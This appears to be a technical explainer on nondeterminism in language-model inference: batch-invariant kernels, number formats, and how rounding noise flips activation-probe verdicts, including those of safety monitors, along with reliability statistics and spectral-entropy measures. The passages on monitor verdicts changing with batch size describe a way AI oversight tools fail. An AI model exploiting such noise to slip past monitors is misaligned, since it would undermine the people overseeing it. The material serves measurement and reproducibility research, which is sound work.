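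Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first on its own and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. The two answers for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The example is unusually prone to rounding error because the terms, added in order, build up to about a billion before cancelling to answers below two million. On a given machine, the discrepancy is exactly the same on every run.

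A server can therefore be deterministic and still give a user different outputs for the same prompt. It would return the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a user controls only their own request, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

### A thousand answers at temperature 0

To measure the effect on text, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Those eight account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, so most of the variety came from later splits.

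If a researcher had averaged an activation measure over the first 100 generated tokens, the runs would have differed only through rounding. Khatri found that in bfloat16, rounding typically moves an activation by about 1 per cent of its length when the batch size changes. If the researcher had averaged over all 1,000 tokens, the values would have come from up to 80 different texts.

The company then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add each text's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, a standard kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens evenly among however many cores it uses. The batch-invariant version always divides them into three blocks of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

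Batch-invariant kernels were slower. Generating 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens with Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds with the standard kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after improvements to the attention kernel.

### Number formats, hardware and near-ties

To measure the effects of hardware and number format, Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). One benchmark was AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The standard deviation of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy across configurations was 9.15 percentage points (nearly three problems) in bfloat16, 5.74 points in float16, a 16-bit format with slightly finer precision, and zero in float32.

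This model writes long chains of reasoning, which give it many chances to diverge. Two models that answer without them had standard deviations below 2 points in bfloat16. On a larger set of 500 mathematics problems, more than 90 per cent of the reasoning model's answers diverged somewhere in bfloat16, compared with 2.2 per cent in float32. Float32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. For a researcher with a few hundred prompts and a model that fits on the GPU, it may be the easiest way to reduce numerical noise.

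Yuan and colleagues found near-ties where answers diverged. In one of them, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent in one configuration, but 46.64 and 46.65 per cent in another.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters 50 times per setting on four types of GPU. Each test prompt shared its batch with randomly chosen exam questions. They compared token probabilities across runs up to the point where any run diverged. Most probabilities hardly changed. Those between about 0.2 and 0.8 changed much more than those near 0 or 1, and the pattern was similar for every model and GPU.

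Because of the softmax function, the same rounding error changes token probabilities more when the candidates are nearly tied. With two candidate tokens, the first has probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(a₁ − a₂)), where a₁ and a₂ are the scores. If rounding widens the gap between the scores by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.525, but a probability of 0.99 rises only to 0.991. Fu and colleagues suggest estimating a model's sensitivity from the token probabilities of a single run. In a reliability study, this would help identify the prompts whose greedy answers are most likely to change.

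Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones. Their comparisons differ, since Fu and colleagues used a single GPU and varied the other prompts, while Yuan and colleagues held the batch size fixed and varied the number of GPUs. Neither group identified a batch size at which researchers can safely ignore this variation.

### Deterministic modes in late 2026

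vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models, both added modes based on batch-invariant kernels. Both leave them off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a page of the program's documentation, still described the mode as beta in November 2026, although it now works on AMD and Intel hardware as well as Nvidia's. vLLM had earlier limited it to Nvidia's H and B series.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports tests of 50 trials each. When prompts shared a 2,048-token opening, SGLang's normal mode produced between 10 and 18 different outputs, depending on the attention kernel, while its deterministic mode produced one. The deterministic mode was 34 per cent slower on average, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

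The slowdown can be much larger on a busy server. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) had SGLang process 11 requests, only one of which needed a deterministic answer. Because the slower kernels apply to the whole batch, throughput fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the two programs' deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per output token.

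Newer designs are meant to reduce this slowdown. *Detent*, by Xin and colleagues, describes a system that keeps many of the fast kernels and fixes only the choices that depend on the batch, which brings the time per token down to 1.04 to 1.17 times normal. The system in *LLM-42*, by Gond and colleagues, generates text at full speed, recomputes it in blocks of fixed shape and discards any tokens that don't match. Both are research systems, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels throughout the training and inference software of the Chinese company DeepSeek, with what the company calls negligible overhead when generating text.

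A researcher running a few hundred prompts can usually tolerate a slowdown of this size. It matters more whether the mode works for her model. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Vosti* by comparing complete sets of next-token scores bit for bit. In the batch test, they ran the same prompts alone and in batches of various sizes. In the re-encoding test, they compared the scores computed during generation with those from reading the same text back in. All tests used bfloat16 on one GPU. The table gives the number of matching pairs with the FlashAttention 3 kernel, except for Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, which uses a different kernel.

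| Software and mode | Llama-3.1-8B, batch | Llama-3.1-8B, re-encoding | Gemma-3-4B, batch | Gemma-3-4B, re-encoding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM, default | 177 of 296 | 53 of 384 | 70 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 193 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| SGLang, default | 156 of 296 | 59 of 384 | 81 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 206 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
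| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 |

Both modes worked as their names suggest for Llama but failed for Gemma. The failure is less surprising given that vLLM's list of validated models includes a Gemma 2 model but no Gemma 3 model. Anyone relying on such a mode should run a similar test on their own model.

Re-encoding a text in default software rarely reproduces the exact numbers from generation, because the two processes can group the additions differently (see the re-encoding columns). This does no harm in the constructed study when the researcher re-encodes every text in the same way. It would matter if she compared re-encoded values for one condition with values recorded during generation for another.

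### Perfect reliability in a fixed configuration

Because exact repeats agree, a researcher can easily get a perfect reliability score without learning anything. Suppose she takes one saved answer for each of her 20 prompts and runs it through the model five times with the same GPU, software, number format and batch. The five spectral entropy values for each answer are identical. The between-text variance is about 0.1125 squared nats (0.09 from the prompts and 0.0225 from sampling the answers), the within-text variance is zero, and the ICC is 0.1125/0.1125 = 1. The minimal detectable change is zero, so any difference would appear real.

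Suppose that changing the batch size moves each text's entropy by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats, a figure invented for illustration. If she had varied the batch size between repeats, the ICC would still have been 0.1125/0.1129, or above 0.99, but the minimal detectable change would have been 1.96 × √2 × 0.02 = 0.055 nats. A difference of 0.03 nats between two versions of a prompt, run at different batch sizes, could then come from the change in batch size alone.

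Kasa and colleagues' classifiers gave bit-for-bit identical scores in a fixed setting, but changing only the batch size in bfloat16 moved as much as 56.7 percentage points of predicted probability from one class to another. These were small models trained from scratch. Using PyTorch's deterministic algorithms does not necessarily prevent such changes, because they guarantee the same result only when the batch has the same shape. Khatri used them and still found that activations changed with the batch size.

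The repeats in a reliability study therefore have to vary whatever will vary when people use the measure. For a monitor on a public server, this means batch sizes from one to the server's maximum, different neighbouring requests and every type of GPU in the fleet. For an analysis that one person runs once on saved texts, a fixed configuration is fine and the numerical noise is zero. But if others will replicate the result on their own machines, the analyst should repeat at least some of the measurements on different hardware.

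If every text goes through the same few configurations, each configuration serves as a session in a test-retest study, and ICC(2,1) is the natural choice because it counts a shift between configurations as error. The number of configurations matters more than the number of passes. A thousand passes at batch size 8 just repeat the same rounding error, so adding batch sizes 1 and 32 would be far more informative.

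A difference in batch size can also be mistaken for an effect of the condition. If the researcher runs her honest prompts in batches of 16 and her deceptive prompts one at a time, part of the difference in their activations may come from rounding, and that part will be the same every time she reruns the script. Mixing both conditions in batches of the same size avoids this.

Differences in text length can also change the results, because software fills out shorter texts in a batch with padding tokens. In Kasa and colleagues' GPT-2 classifiers, padding on the left shifted the position number of every real token, and changing the amount of padding changed the predicted label in about one in five comparisons. A batch-invariant kernel would not have helped, because the model was receiving a different input. In the same test, no labels changed for Qwen3, which encodes positions relative to one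 another.

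## How far activations move when batch size or number format changes: a 2026 measurement

The figure of 0.02 nats for the effect of batch size on spectral entropy was invented, but researchers have measured how batch size affects activations. For *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, a September 2026 preprint, Khatri ran the same texts through the same models in several configurations and compared the activations.

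Khatri tested three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B) on two simple tasks, deciding whether a film review is positive and whether a text message is spam. Each model read a text and then generated tokens greedily, with a batch size of 4, 8 or 16 and one of three number formats. At four depths, from block 3 to the final block, he stored the activations for the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens.

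For every combination of model, format, task, depth and position, he trained three probes on activations from batches of 4: a logistic regression and two small neural networks. He then tested each of the 768 probes on activations from all the model's other configurations, which gave 5,568 comparisons.

### Three number formats

Computers store a number in something like scientific notation, with an exponent for its rough size and a mantissa for its digits. The number of mantissa bits determines how finely the computer can round.

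| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Gap between 1 and the next number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| float32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 |
| float16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 |

Float16 and bfloat16 take up the same memory, but bfloat16 has three fewer mantissa bits, so the gaps between the numbers it can represent are 8 times as wide. It covers the same range as float32, whereas the largest value float16 can hold is 65,504. Some of Gemma-3-4B's activations are larger than that, so Khatri left out float16 for this model.

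### The noise floor at the prompt

Khatri's main measure is the relative distance between the activations xₐ and x_b that two runs produce for the same token:

d = ‖xₐ − x_b‖ / ‖xₐ‖

The table gives the median relative distance between the two runs' activations at the last prompt token. If an activation has a length of 100 and a change of batch size moves it by 1, the relative distance is 0.01, or 1 per cent. Both runs have processed the same text at that token, so the whole distance is numerical noise.

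| What changed between the runs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batch size, in float32 | 0 | 0 | 0.00005% |
| Batch size, in float16 | 0.17% | 0.13% | excluded |
| Batch size, in bfloat16 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.49% |
| float32 to float16 | 0.16% | 0.11% | excluded |
| float32 to bfloat16 | 1.0% | 0.85% | 0.44% |

In float32, the two larger models' activations were bit-for-bit identical at every batch size. In bfloat16, the noise floor for these models was about 1 per cent, nearly eight times the float16 figure, as expected given that bfloat16 has three fewer mantissa bits. In both 16-bit formats, changing the batch size moved the typical activation coordinate in these models by three of the format's rounding steps.

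Changing the text can move activations much further than changing the batch size or number format. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), typing errors in prompts rotated the activation at the mistyped word by 43 to 56 degrees in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a newer Gemma model. If the vector's length stays the same, a 43-degree rotation is a relative distance of about 0.73, more than 50 times the bfloat16 noise floor. A 1 per cent shift can rotate a vector by only about 0.6 degrees. The effect of a typing error fades quickly over the following tokens, however, so a probe that reads the end of the prompt may have to detect a much smaller change.

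The relative distance is a noise floor for whole vectors, but a number computed from them, such as the norm, can vary much less. Two vectors' lengths can't differ by more than the distance between the vectors, so noise of 1 per cent changes the norm by at most 1 per cent. The usual change should be far smaller, about 0.02 per cent if the rounding noise has a random direction, because a random shift in 4,096 dimensions has only about 1/64 of its length along any particular direction. Khatri found that the noise affects the directions in which activations vary most, so assuming a random direction is probably too optimistic for measures that depend on those directions. Anyone who needs the noise floor of a particular measure has to compute that measure in both runs.

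### Batch sizes as independent draws

Khatri's measurements suggest that batches of 8 are no closer a match for batches of 16 than batches of 4 are. Khatri compared the three distances d(4, 8), d(8, 16) and d(4, 16). If the error drifted steadily in one direction as batches grew, d(4, 16) would equal the sum of the other two. If each batch size produced its own unrelated error, all three distances would be about the same. Since d(4, 8) and d(8, 16) were both 1.3 per cent, d(4, 16) would be 2.6 per cent under drift and about 1.3 per cent under unrelated errors. The measurements fitted unrelated errors better.

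This test is fairly coarse, because if each increase in batch size added a new random error, d(4, 16) would be 1.3 × √2 = 1.8 per cent, which is also closer to 1.3 than to 2.6. But errors are unlikely to build up this way, because the batch size only determines how a kernel divides its sums, and the division for 16 texts does not start from the division for 8.

Float32 has almost no rounding error compared with bfloat16, so the distance from a float32 run to a bfloat16 run is roughly the error of the bfloat16 run. If two bfloat16 runs had completely independent errors of that size, they would be √2 ≈ 1.41 times as far from each other as from the float32 run. The ratios in the table are lower, at about 1.3 for Llama, 1.2 for Qwen and 1.1 for Gemma. Some of the rounding error therefore seems to be common to all batch sizes, presumably because many operations round in the same way whatever the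 batch. The comparison is rough, since it uses medians, and for Llama and Qwen the GPU changed along with the format. The change of GPU does not explain the low ratios, because Gemma ran on one type of GPU throughout and has the lowest ratio.

A researcher therefore gains little by using a batch size close but not equal to the original. Averaging over several batch sizes would reduce the part of the error that is independent across batch sizes, but not the part they share.

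### Little growth with depth

Each layer works on the output of the one before, so rounding errors could compound from layer to layer. In Khatri's data, the relative distance grew by a median factor of only 1.5 between block 3 and the final block. Llama has about 28 layers between those points, so the distance grew by roughly 1.5 per cent per layer. Growth of 10 per cent per layer would have made the distance 14 times as large.

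A likely reason is that each layer adds an update to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector tends to grow along with the error. Khatri also rotated one run's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measured the remaining mismatch. This grew by a factor of 2.1, more than the relative distance, because a few very large coordinates that grow with depth dominate it. Most of the noise is already present at block 3, so reading an earlier layer does not avoid it.

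### From rounding to different words

During generation, rounding can also change which tokens the model processes. When Khatri changed the batch size in bfloat16, the first generated token differed in 2.1 per cent of cases, and by the 20th token the tokens differed in 25 per cent. In float16 these figures were 0.4 and 3.6 per cent. In float32 no token changed at any position he recorded.

This splits the relative distances into two groups. At token 20, 74 per cent of the bfloat16 comparisons at block 3 were still below about 0.03, and another 24 per cent were between about 0.3 and 3, as one would expect for vectors for different words. Only 1.5 per cent fell in between. No single average describes both groups. The median would be close to the noise floor at the prompt and miss the larger distances, while the mean would be perhaps 0.25, a distance that almost none of the texts have.

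Khatri used this gap to classify texts, counting two runs as diverged if their activations at block 3 were more than 0.1 apart. Any other threshold within the gap would have changed the share classified as diverged by at most 1.5 percentage points. He later reconstructed the tokens from stored scores, and the shares based on those tokens were, on average, within about one point of the shares based on activations.

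If answers kept diverging at the same rate, about 1.4 per cent per token, 94 per cent would have diverged by token 200, the length of the answers in the constructed study. The rate is unlikely to be constant in practice, and it depends heavily on the prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman all agreed for the first 102 tokens. Still, if a researcher generates 20 answers greedily in bfloat16 and a colleague repeats the work with another batch size, about five of the answers should have diverged by token 20.

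Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) also compared bfloat16 with float16, in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*. Repeated runs within each format were bit-for-bit identical, but 49 to 100 per cent of prompts produced different text between formats, depending on the model and benchmark. Khatri's figure for the same change of format was about 30 per cent by token 20, but Du and colleagues compared whole answers to mathematics and programming problems, which gave the texts much longer to diverge.

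With the small model TinyLlama, 59 of 100 mathematics prompts diverged. At the point of divergence, the median gap between the scores of the top two tokens was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases it was exactly zero. For prompts that did not diverge, the median gap at comparable points was 5.9. Exact ties are common in bfloat16 because the values it can represent are far apart. Between 16 and 32 they are 0.125 apart, so scores of 20.03 and 19.98 both become 20.

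Du and colleagues also found that the amount of error built up in the model's layers did not distinguish steps where the token changed from steps where it didn't. The relative distance at the prompt is therefore a poor predictor of which texts will diverge, and the gap between the top two scores is a much better one. Recomputing the final scoring step in float32 whenever that gap was below 0.001 raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU, but it did not help at batch sizes of 8 or more.

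### How often a probe changes its verdict

Khatri took probes trained on float32 activations from the final block, gave each one the activations from both runs, and counted how often its classification of a text changed. Averaged over every pair of configurations, 0.076 per cent of classifications changed at the prompt, or about one in 1,300. At the 20th generated token, 2.8 per cent changed.

| What changed between the runs | Different first token | Different token at position 20 | Verdicts changed at the prompt | Verdicts changed at token 20 |
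| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batch size, in float32 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Batch size, in float16 | 0.36% | 3.6% | 0.018% | 0.63% |
| Batch size, in bfloat16 | 2.05% | 25.1% | 0.143% | 3.63% |
| float32 to float16 | 0.36% | 4.7% | 0.012% | 0.72% |
| float32 to bfloat16 | 2.57% | 31.7% | 0.117% | 4.37% |
| bfloat16 to float16 | 2.85% | 29.7% | 0.102% | 4.05% |

At token 20, diverged texts made up about a fifth of the comparisons but about 96 per cent of the changed probe verdicts. The verdict changed in 12.9 per cent of comparisons where the texts had diverged. Where the tokens matched at every recorded position, the rate stayed between 0.12 and 0.15 per cent at all three generated tokens. The rate among diverged texts was similar whatever had caused the divergence, between 12.5 and 15.8 per cent. The configuration thus affects how often the text diverges, but has little influence on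 how often the probe's verdict changes once the text has diverged.

The rate for matching texts is about twice the rate at the prompt. Khatri thinks the most likely explanation is that some of these texts diverged but happened to have the same tokens at the positions he recorded.

The probes classified the original review or message, whose correct label is the same in both runs, so when a probe's verdict changed, at least one of the two verdicts was wrong. If a monitor judges the model's own answer, its verdict may change because the two answers deserve different verdicts or because the monitor made an error. Telling these apart would require labelling each answer separately.

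The probes were about as accurate on diverged texts as on matching ones, with average accuracy differing by less than 0.25 percentage points at every position and neither group consistently higher. Even on matching texts, accuracy fell from 94.6 per cent at the prompt to 87.7 per cent at token 20. By then, more texts were close to a probe's decision boundary, where a small change in the input can change the probe's classification.

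The size of this margin also explains why the model's next token changes more often than a probe's classification. Under the same bfloat16 batch change and at the same prompt token, 2.1 per cent of next tokens changed, compared with 0.14 per cent of probe classifications. A logistic regression probe projects the activation onto one direction and compares the result with a threshold, and most texts are far from that threshold. The model picks the highest of more than 100,000 scores, and the top two are often nearly tied.

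### Why average accuracy barely changed

At the prompt, moving a probe to another configuration did not change its accuracy in 74 per cent of cases and never changed it by more than 0.47 percentage points, equivalent to five of the 1,066 film reviews in the test set. At token 20, where 2.8 per cent of verdicts changed, accuracy changed by an average of 0.31 points.

The difference arises because changed verdicts can cancel out. In a task with two possible answers, every changed verdict becomes either right or wrong. If 15 verdicts in a test of 1,000 texts become wrong and 13 become right, 28 have changed but accuracy has fallen by only 0.2 percentage points. At token 20, Khatri counted 6,671 changes from the first class to the second and 6,813 in the opposite direction.

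Chance alone would produce about this much cancellation. The two test sets contain 935 texts on average, so 2.8 per cent is about 26 changed verdicts. If each change were equally likely to correct an error or create one, the net change would average about four texts, or 0.43 points. Khatri's figure is a little lower, partly because some pairs of configurations produced no changes. At the same rate, 100,000 texts would give about 2,760 changed verdicts, but accuracy would typically move by only 0.04 points. A larger test set therefore makes accuracy look more stable without making any one text's verdict less likely to change.

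Du and colleagues found similar changes in what models write. Switching between bfloat16 and float16 changed 19 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's answers to a set of mathematics problems from right to wrong or the reverse.

The simplest remedy is to report per-example agreement, the share of texts that receive the same verdict in both runs. It was 97.2 per cent at token 20. But high agreement can be misleading when one verdict is rare. If a monitor flags 1 per cent of messages in each run and none are the same, the two runs still agree on 98 per cent.

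Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two runs would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the runs were unrelated but each kept its own rate of flagging. For the monitor that flags 1 per cent, pₑ = 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802, so κ = (0.98 − 0.9802)/0.0198 ≈ −0.01, which is no agreement beyond chance. In Khatri's data, kappa was 0.999 at the prompt and 0.941 at token 20. Both values are high, and they are close to the raw agreement because his probes' verdicts were split more evenly.

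The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it doesn't depend on a classification threshold. Khatri reports AUROC changes of at most 0.05 percentage points, which means the probes separated the two classes almost equally well in every configuration. Scores for individual texts could still have changed, because the AUROC would stay the same if, for example, two spam messages exchanged scores. The reported changes are also signed and combine 174 pairs of runs, so increases in some pairs may have offset decreases in others.

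The correlation between texts' scores in the two runs measures retest reliability more directly. It was 1.000 at the prompt and 0.961 at token 20. Both figures include the float32 batch comparisons, in which nothing changed, so the correlation for bfloat16 alone is probably lower.

### Similar clouds, different neighbours

Instead of using probes, many researchers compare sets of activations directly, often with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For matrices X and Y with one row per text and the average row subtracted, linear CKA is

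‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It equals 1 if the two sets of activations are the same apart from rotation and overall scale. At the prompt, it was at least 0.995 for every pair of configurations.

Small random noise has little effect on CKA because CKA falls roughly in proportion to the square of the noise. Noise of 1 per cent should lower it by about 0.01² = 0.0001, and the medians for Llama and Qwen after a bfloat16 batch change were 0.9999. CKA can be this high even if every activation has moved.

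Khatri also found each text's ten nearest neighbours, meaning the texts with the closest activations, and compared the lists from the two runs. The overlap is the number of texts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If nine of ten neighbours match, the overlap is 9/11 = 0.82. The average overlap at the prompt was about 0.95 after a bfloat16 batch change, as it would be if one text in four lost a single neighbour and the rest lost none. Noise too small to affect the overall arrangement can still reverse the order of two texts that are almost equally close, so the five nearest neighbours were a little less stable than the 50 nearest.

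When the batch size changed under bfloat16, CKA had fallen to 0.64 and neighbour overlap to 0.45 by token 20, because a quarter of the texts had continued with different words. Methods that classify a text by its nearest neighbours, and analyses that interpret individual neighbours, are therefore more sensitive to batch size and number format than Khatri's probes.

The participation ratio hardly changed. Like spectral entropy, it measures how many directions the activations use. The median ratio between its values in two runs was 1.000, and 90 per cent of the ratios were between 0.97 and 1.03. But Khatri computed it from one token position across a set of texts, whereas the constructed study computes spectral entropy from all the tokens of one text.

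### How far the results carry

Batches of 4 to 16 are small for a busy server, and the software may choose other kernels for larger ones. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) covers batch sizes of 1, 16, 32 and 64 for models with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adapt a model to a task. With two of the three kernels tested, ten repeats at the same batch size gave identical text. However, about 39 per cent of outputs at the larger sizes differed from those at batch size 1. Khatri's figure was 25 per cent, but the workloads were different, so batch size may not explain the gap.

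The third LoRA kernel can give different outputs on exact repeats because it adds partial sums in whatever order the GPU's threads finish. Between 37 and 40 per cent of its outputs changed even when the batch size stayed the same. With such a kernel, fixing the configuration does not remove numerical noise.

Khatri ran Llama and Qwen on an Nvidia A100 GPU in float32 but on a smaller L4 in the 16-bit formats, so for these two models any comparison between float32 and a 16-bit format also changes the GPU. His conclusions about probes held when he kept only comparisons made on one type of GPU, but he cannot say how much the GPU contributed by itself. The perfect float32 agreement may also depend on the A100 and its kernels. Gemma's float32 activations, computed on the L4, differed slightly between batch sizes, and Yuan and colleagues found some diverging answers in float32 with much longer texts.

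Khatri trained each probe only once, with one random seed. Retraining the probes with another seed would also change some verdicts, and without knowing how many, it is hard to judge whether a change of 0.47 points is large. He names this as the main measurement still to do. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) has a baseline of this kind for fine-tuning, the further training that turns a basic model into an assistant. It repeated the fine-tuning 20 times with different seeds. The 190 pairs of fine-tuned models were 0.030 to 0.039 apart, while the original model was 0.057 to 0.064 from the fine-tuned ones. If the original were just another member of the group, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5 per cent, of being the odd one out. The effect of fine-tuning was also outside the range of the reruns when measured by a relative distance between activations,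 much like Khatri's.

Khatri's study is a single-author preprint covering models of 4 to 8 billion parameters that use all their weights for every token. Khatri did not test models that use only some of their weights at a time, as many larger ones do, or models compressed to 8 bits or fewer per weight. Du and colleagues independently confirm that small differences in precision can change the generated text, but the evidence for the distances between activations comes mainly from Khatri's data.

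The two tasks were also easy. At the prompt, probes identified spam with 97 to 99 per cent accuracy and the sentiment of reviews with 85 to 87 per cent. Safety monitors usually face harder cases and must keep false alarms rare, so more texts may be near the threshold and more verdicts may change. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), an earlier study by Khatri and two colleagues, trained probes to detect harmful content in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes' F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 99 per cent on one benchmark but 83 and 84 per cent on the other two. If rounding noise affects probes mainly near their thresholds, the two harder benchmarks would be better for measuring it.

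That earlier study covered only the final layer of one model. *Do all LLMs know when they're being harmful?* (Khatri and Chan, 2026) is a reproducibility study that tests whether safety probes that work in one model family also work in others. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* keeps the model fixed and changes only how the computer runs it. Success in one kind of test does not imply success in the other, since a method could detect harm well in every model family and still classify some texts differently when the server's batch size changed.

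## Spectral entropy: what changes it when the condition has not changed

Khatri measured how much rounding changes activation vectors, but not how much it changes their spectral entropy. The formula for spectral entropy gives a rough estimate of that change, which is small. Text length has a much larger effect, and a few very large activation values can have an even larger one. Several different quantities are called "spectral entropy" or something similar, and a noise floor for one does not apply to the others.

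### Quantities with similar names

Spectral entropy is the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλⱼ is each eigenvalue's share of the total. Jha and Reagen compute it for activations inside feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. They note that it is equivalent to von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics. The von Neumann entropy of a normalised covariance matrix is therefore the same quantity.

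Signal processing has an older spectral entropy, computed over frequencies. To apply it to a language model, a researcher could take the norm of each successive token's activation, subtract the average norm, and use a Fourier transform to find the strength Fₖ of the oscillation at each frequency k. Each frequency's share of the power would be qₖ = |Fₖ|²/Σ|Fⱼ|², and the entropy would be −Σ qₖ ln qₖ. If the norm alternated regularly between two values, all the power would be at one frequency and the entropy would be 0. Shuffling the activations would change this entropy but not the covariance version, which ignores token order.

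*The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) defines layer hidden entropy as the entropy of the softmax shares exp(hᵢ)/Σ exp(hⱼ) of a single token's activation h. Unlike the covariance version, this entropy depends on the vector's length. Doubling the vector (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0) lowers its hidden entropy from 0.83 to 0.44. Doubling every activation in a text would multiply all the covariance eigenvalues by four, which leaves their shares, and so their entropy, unchanged.

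In four models, Zhang and colleagues found that the activation norm correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 with the strength of features they had linked to reasoning, while layer hidden entropy correlated at −0.20 to −0.70 with the same features. Vector length may explain part of the entropy result. Longer vectors tend to have lower hidden entropy, so we would expect a negative correlation even if entropy gave no information beyond the norm.

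*Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (Khazem, 2026) computes spectral entropy from attention weights, which set how much each token draws on every other token. It averages the weights over a layer's attention heads, makes the resulting matrix symmetric and converts it into a graph Laplacian, a standard matrix description of a network. The entropy is computed from the shares exp(−βλₖ)/Σ exp(−βλⱼ), where the λ are the Laplacian's eigenvalues and β is a setting analogous to inverse temperature in physics.

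| Entropy of | Used by | Upper limit for T tokens and D coordinates | Effect of doubling all activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariance eigenvalues | Jha and Reagen | ln(T − 1) or ln D, whichever is smaller | None |
| Fourier power of the norm series | Signal processing | About ln(T/2) | None |
| Softmax of one activation | Zhang and colleagues | ln D | Usually falls |
| Boltzmann weights of the attention Laplacian | Khazem | ln T | Not computed from activations |

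### Participation ratio and effective rank

The participation ratio is 1/Σ pᵢ², and the effective rank is usually defined as e^H. Both are rough counts of the directions in use, and both equal k when k directions have equal shares. For p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the participation ratio is 1/0.54 = 1.85 and the effective rank is 2.23. The participation ratio is never larger than the effective rank, because squaring the shares gives small ones very little weight.

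The two measures can therefore respond differently to the same change. Suppose 10 per cent of the variance moves from these three directions into 100 very small ones. The effective rank doubles from 2.23 to 4.5, but the participation ratio rises only from 1.85 to 2.3. A researcher who sees spectral entropy rise while the participation ratio stays flat should look at the small eigenvalues.

Other choices matter as much as the choice between these two. Some measures, including RankMe, use the singular values of the activation matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. This raises the entropy in the example from 0.80 to 1.02 nats.

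Centring matters even more. Suppose the average activation accounts for three quarters of the squared length of the activations in a text, and H is 3.2 nats after centring. Without centring, one direction would hold about 75 per cent of the total and H would be about 1.4. Any change in H caused by the other directions would be about a quarter as large.

### How a small change in the eigenvalues changes H

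Suppose that between two runs each eigenvalue λᵢ changes by a small relative amount δᵢ, so that it becomes λᵢ(1 + δᵢ). The total variance then changes by the relative amount m = Σ pⱼδⱼ, and each share changes by dpᵢ = pᵢ(δᵢ − m). The entropy changes by −Σ dpᵢ(ln pᵢ + 1), where the 1 drops out because the changes in the shares add up to zero. Substituting for dpᵢ and using Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = −H gives

dH = −Σ pᵢ δᵢ (ln pᵢ + H)

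For eigenvalue shares p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the spectral entropy H is 0.802. If the first eigenvalue rises by 1 per cent, dH = −0.7 × 0.01 × (−0.357 + 0.802) = −0.003. Recomputing H from the new shares gives the same answer.

Raising an eigenvalue lowers the entropy H if its share of the total is above e^−H, which is 0.45 here, and raises H if its share is below that. A 1 per cent rise in either the second or the third eigenvalue would increase H by about 0.0015. If all three eigenvalues rose by 1 per cent, H would not change.

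Spectral entropy is therefore not very sensitive to small changes in the eigenvalues. In this example, the first eigenvalue would have to rise by about 60 per cent to lower H by 0.15 nats, the run-to-run standard deviation in the constructed study.

### A rough estimate of the rounding noise

In Khatri's bfloat16 data, changing the batch size moved activations by about 1 per cent of their length. The noise therefore has about ε = 0.01² = 0.0001 of the activations' squared length. If it spreads evenly over 4,096 directions, it raises the entropy by at most about

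ε(1 + ln(1/ε) + ln 4096 − H)

For H = 3.2 nats, this is 0.0001 × (1 + 9.2 + 8.3 − 3.2) = 0.0015, and for the three-direction example it is 0.0018. By this rough calculation, the effect should be about 0.002 nats or less. That is about a tenth of the 0.02 nats invented earlier to illustrate the effect of batch size, and far below the sampling noise of 0.15.

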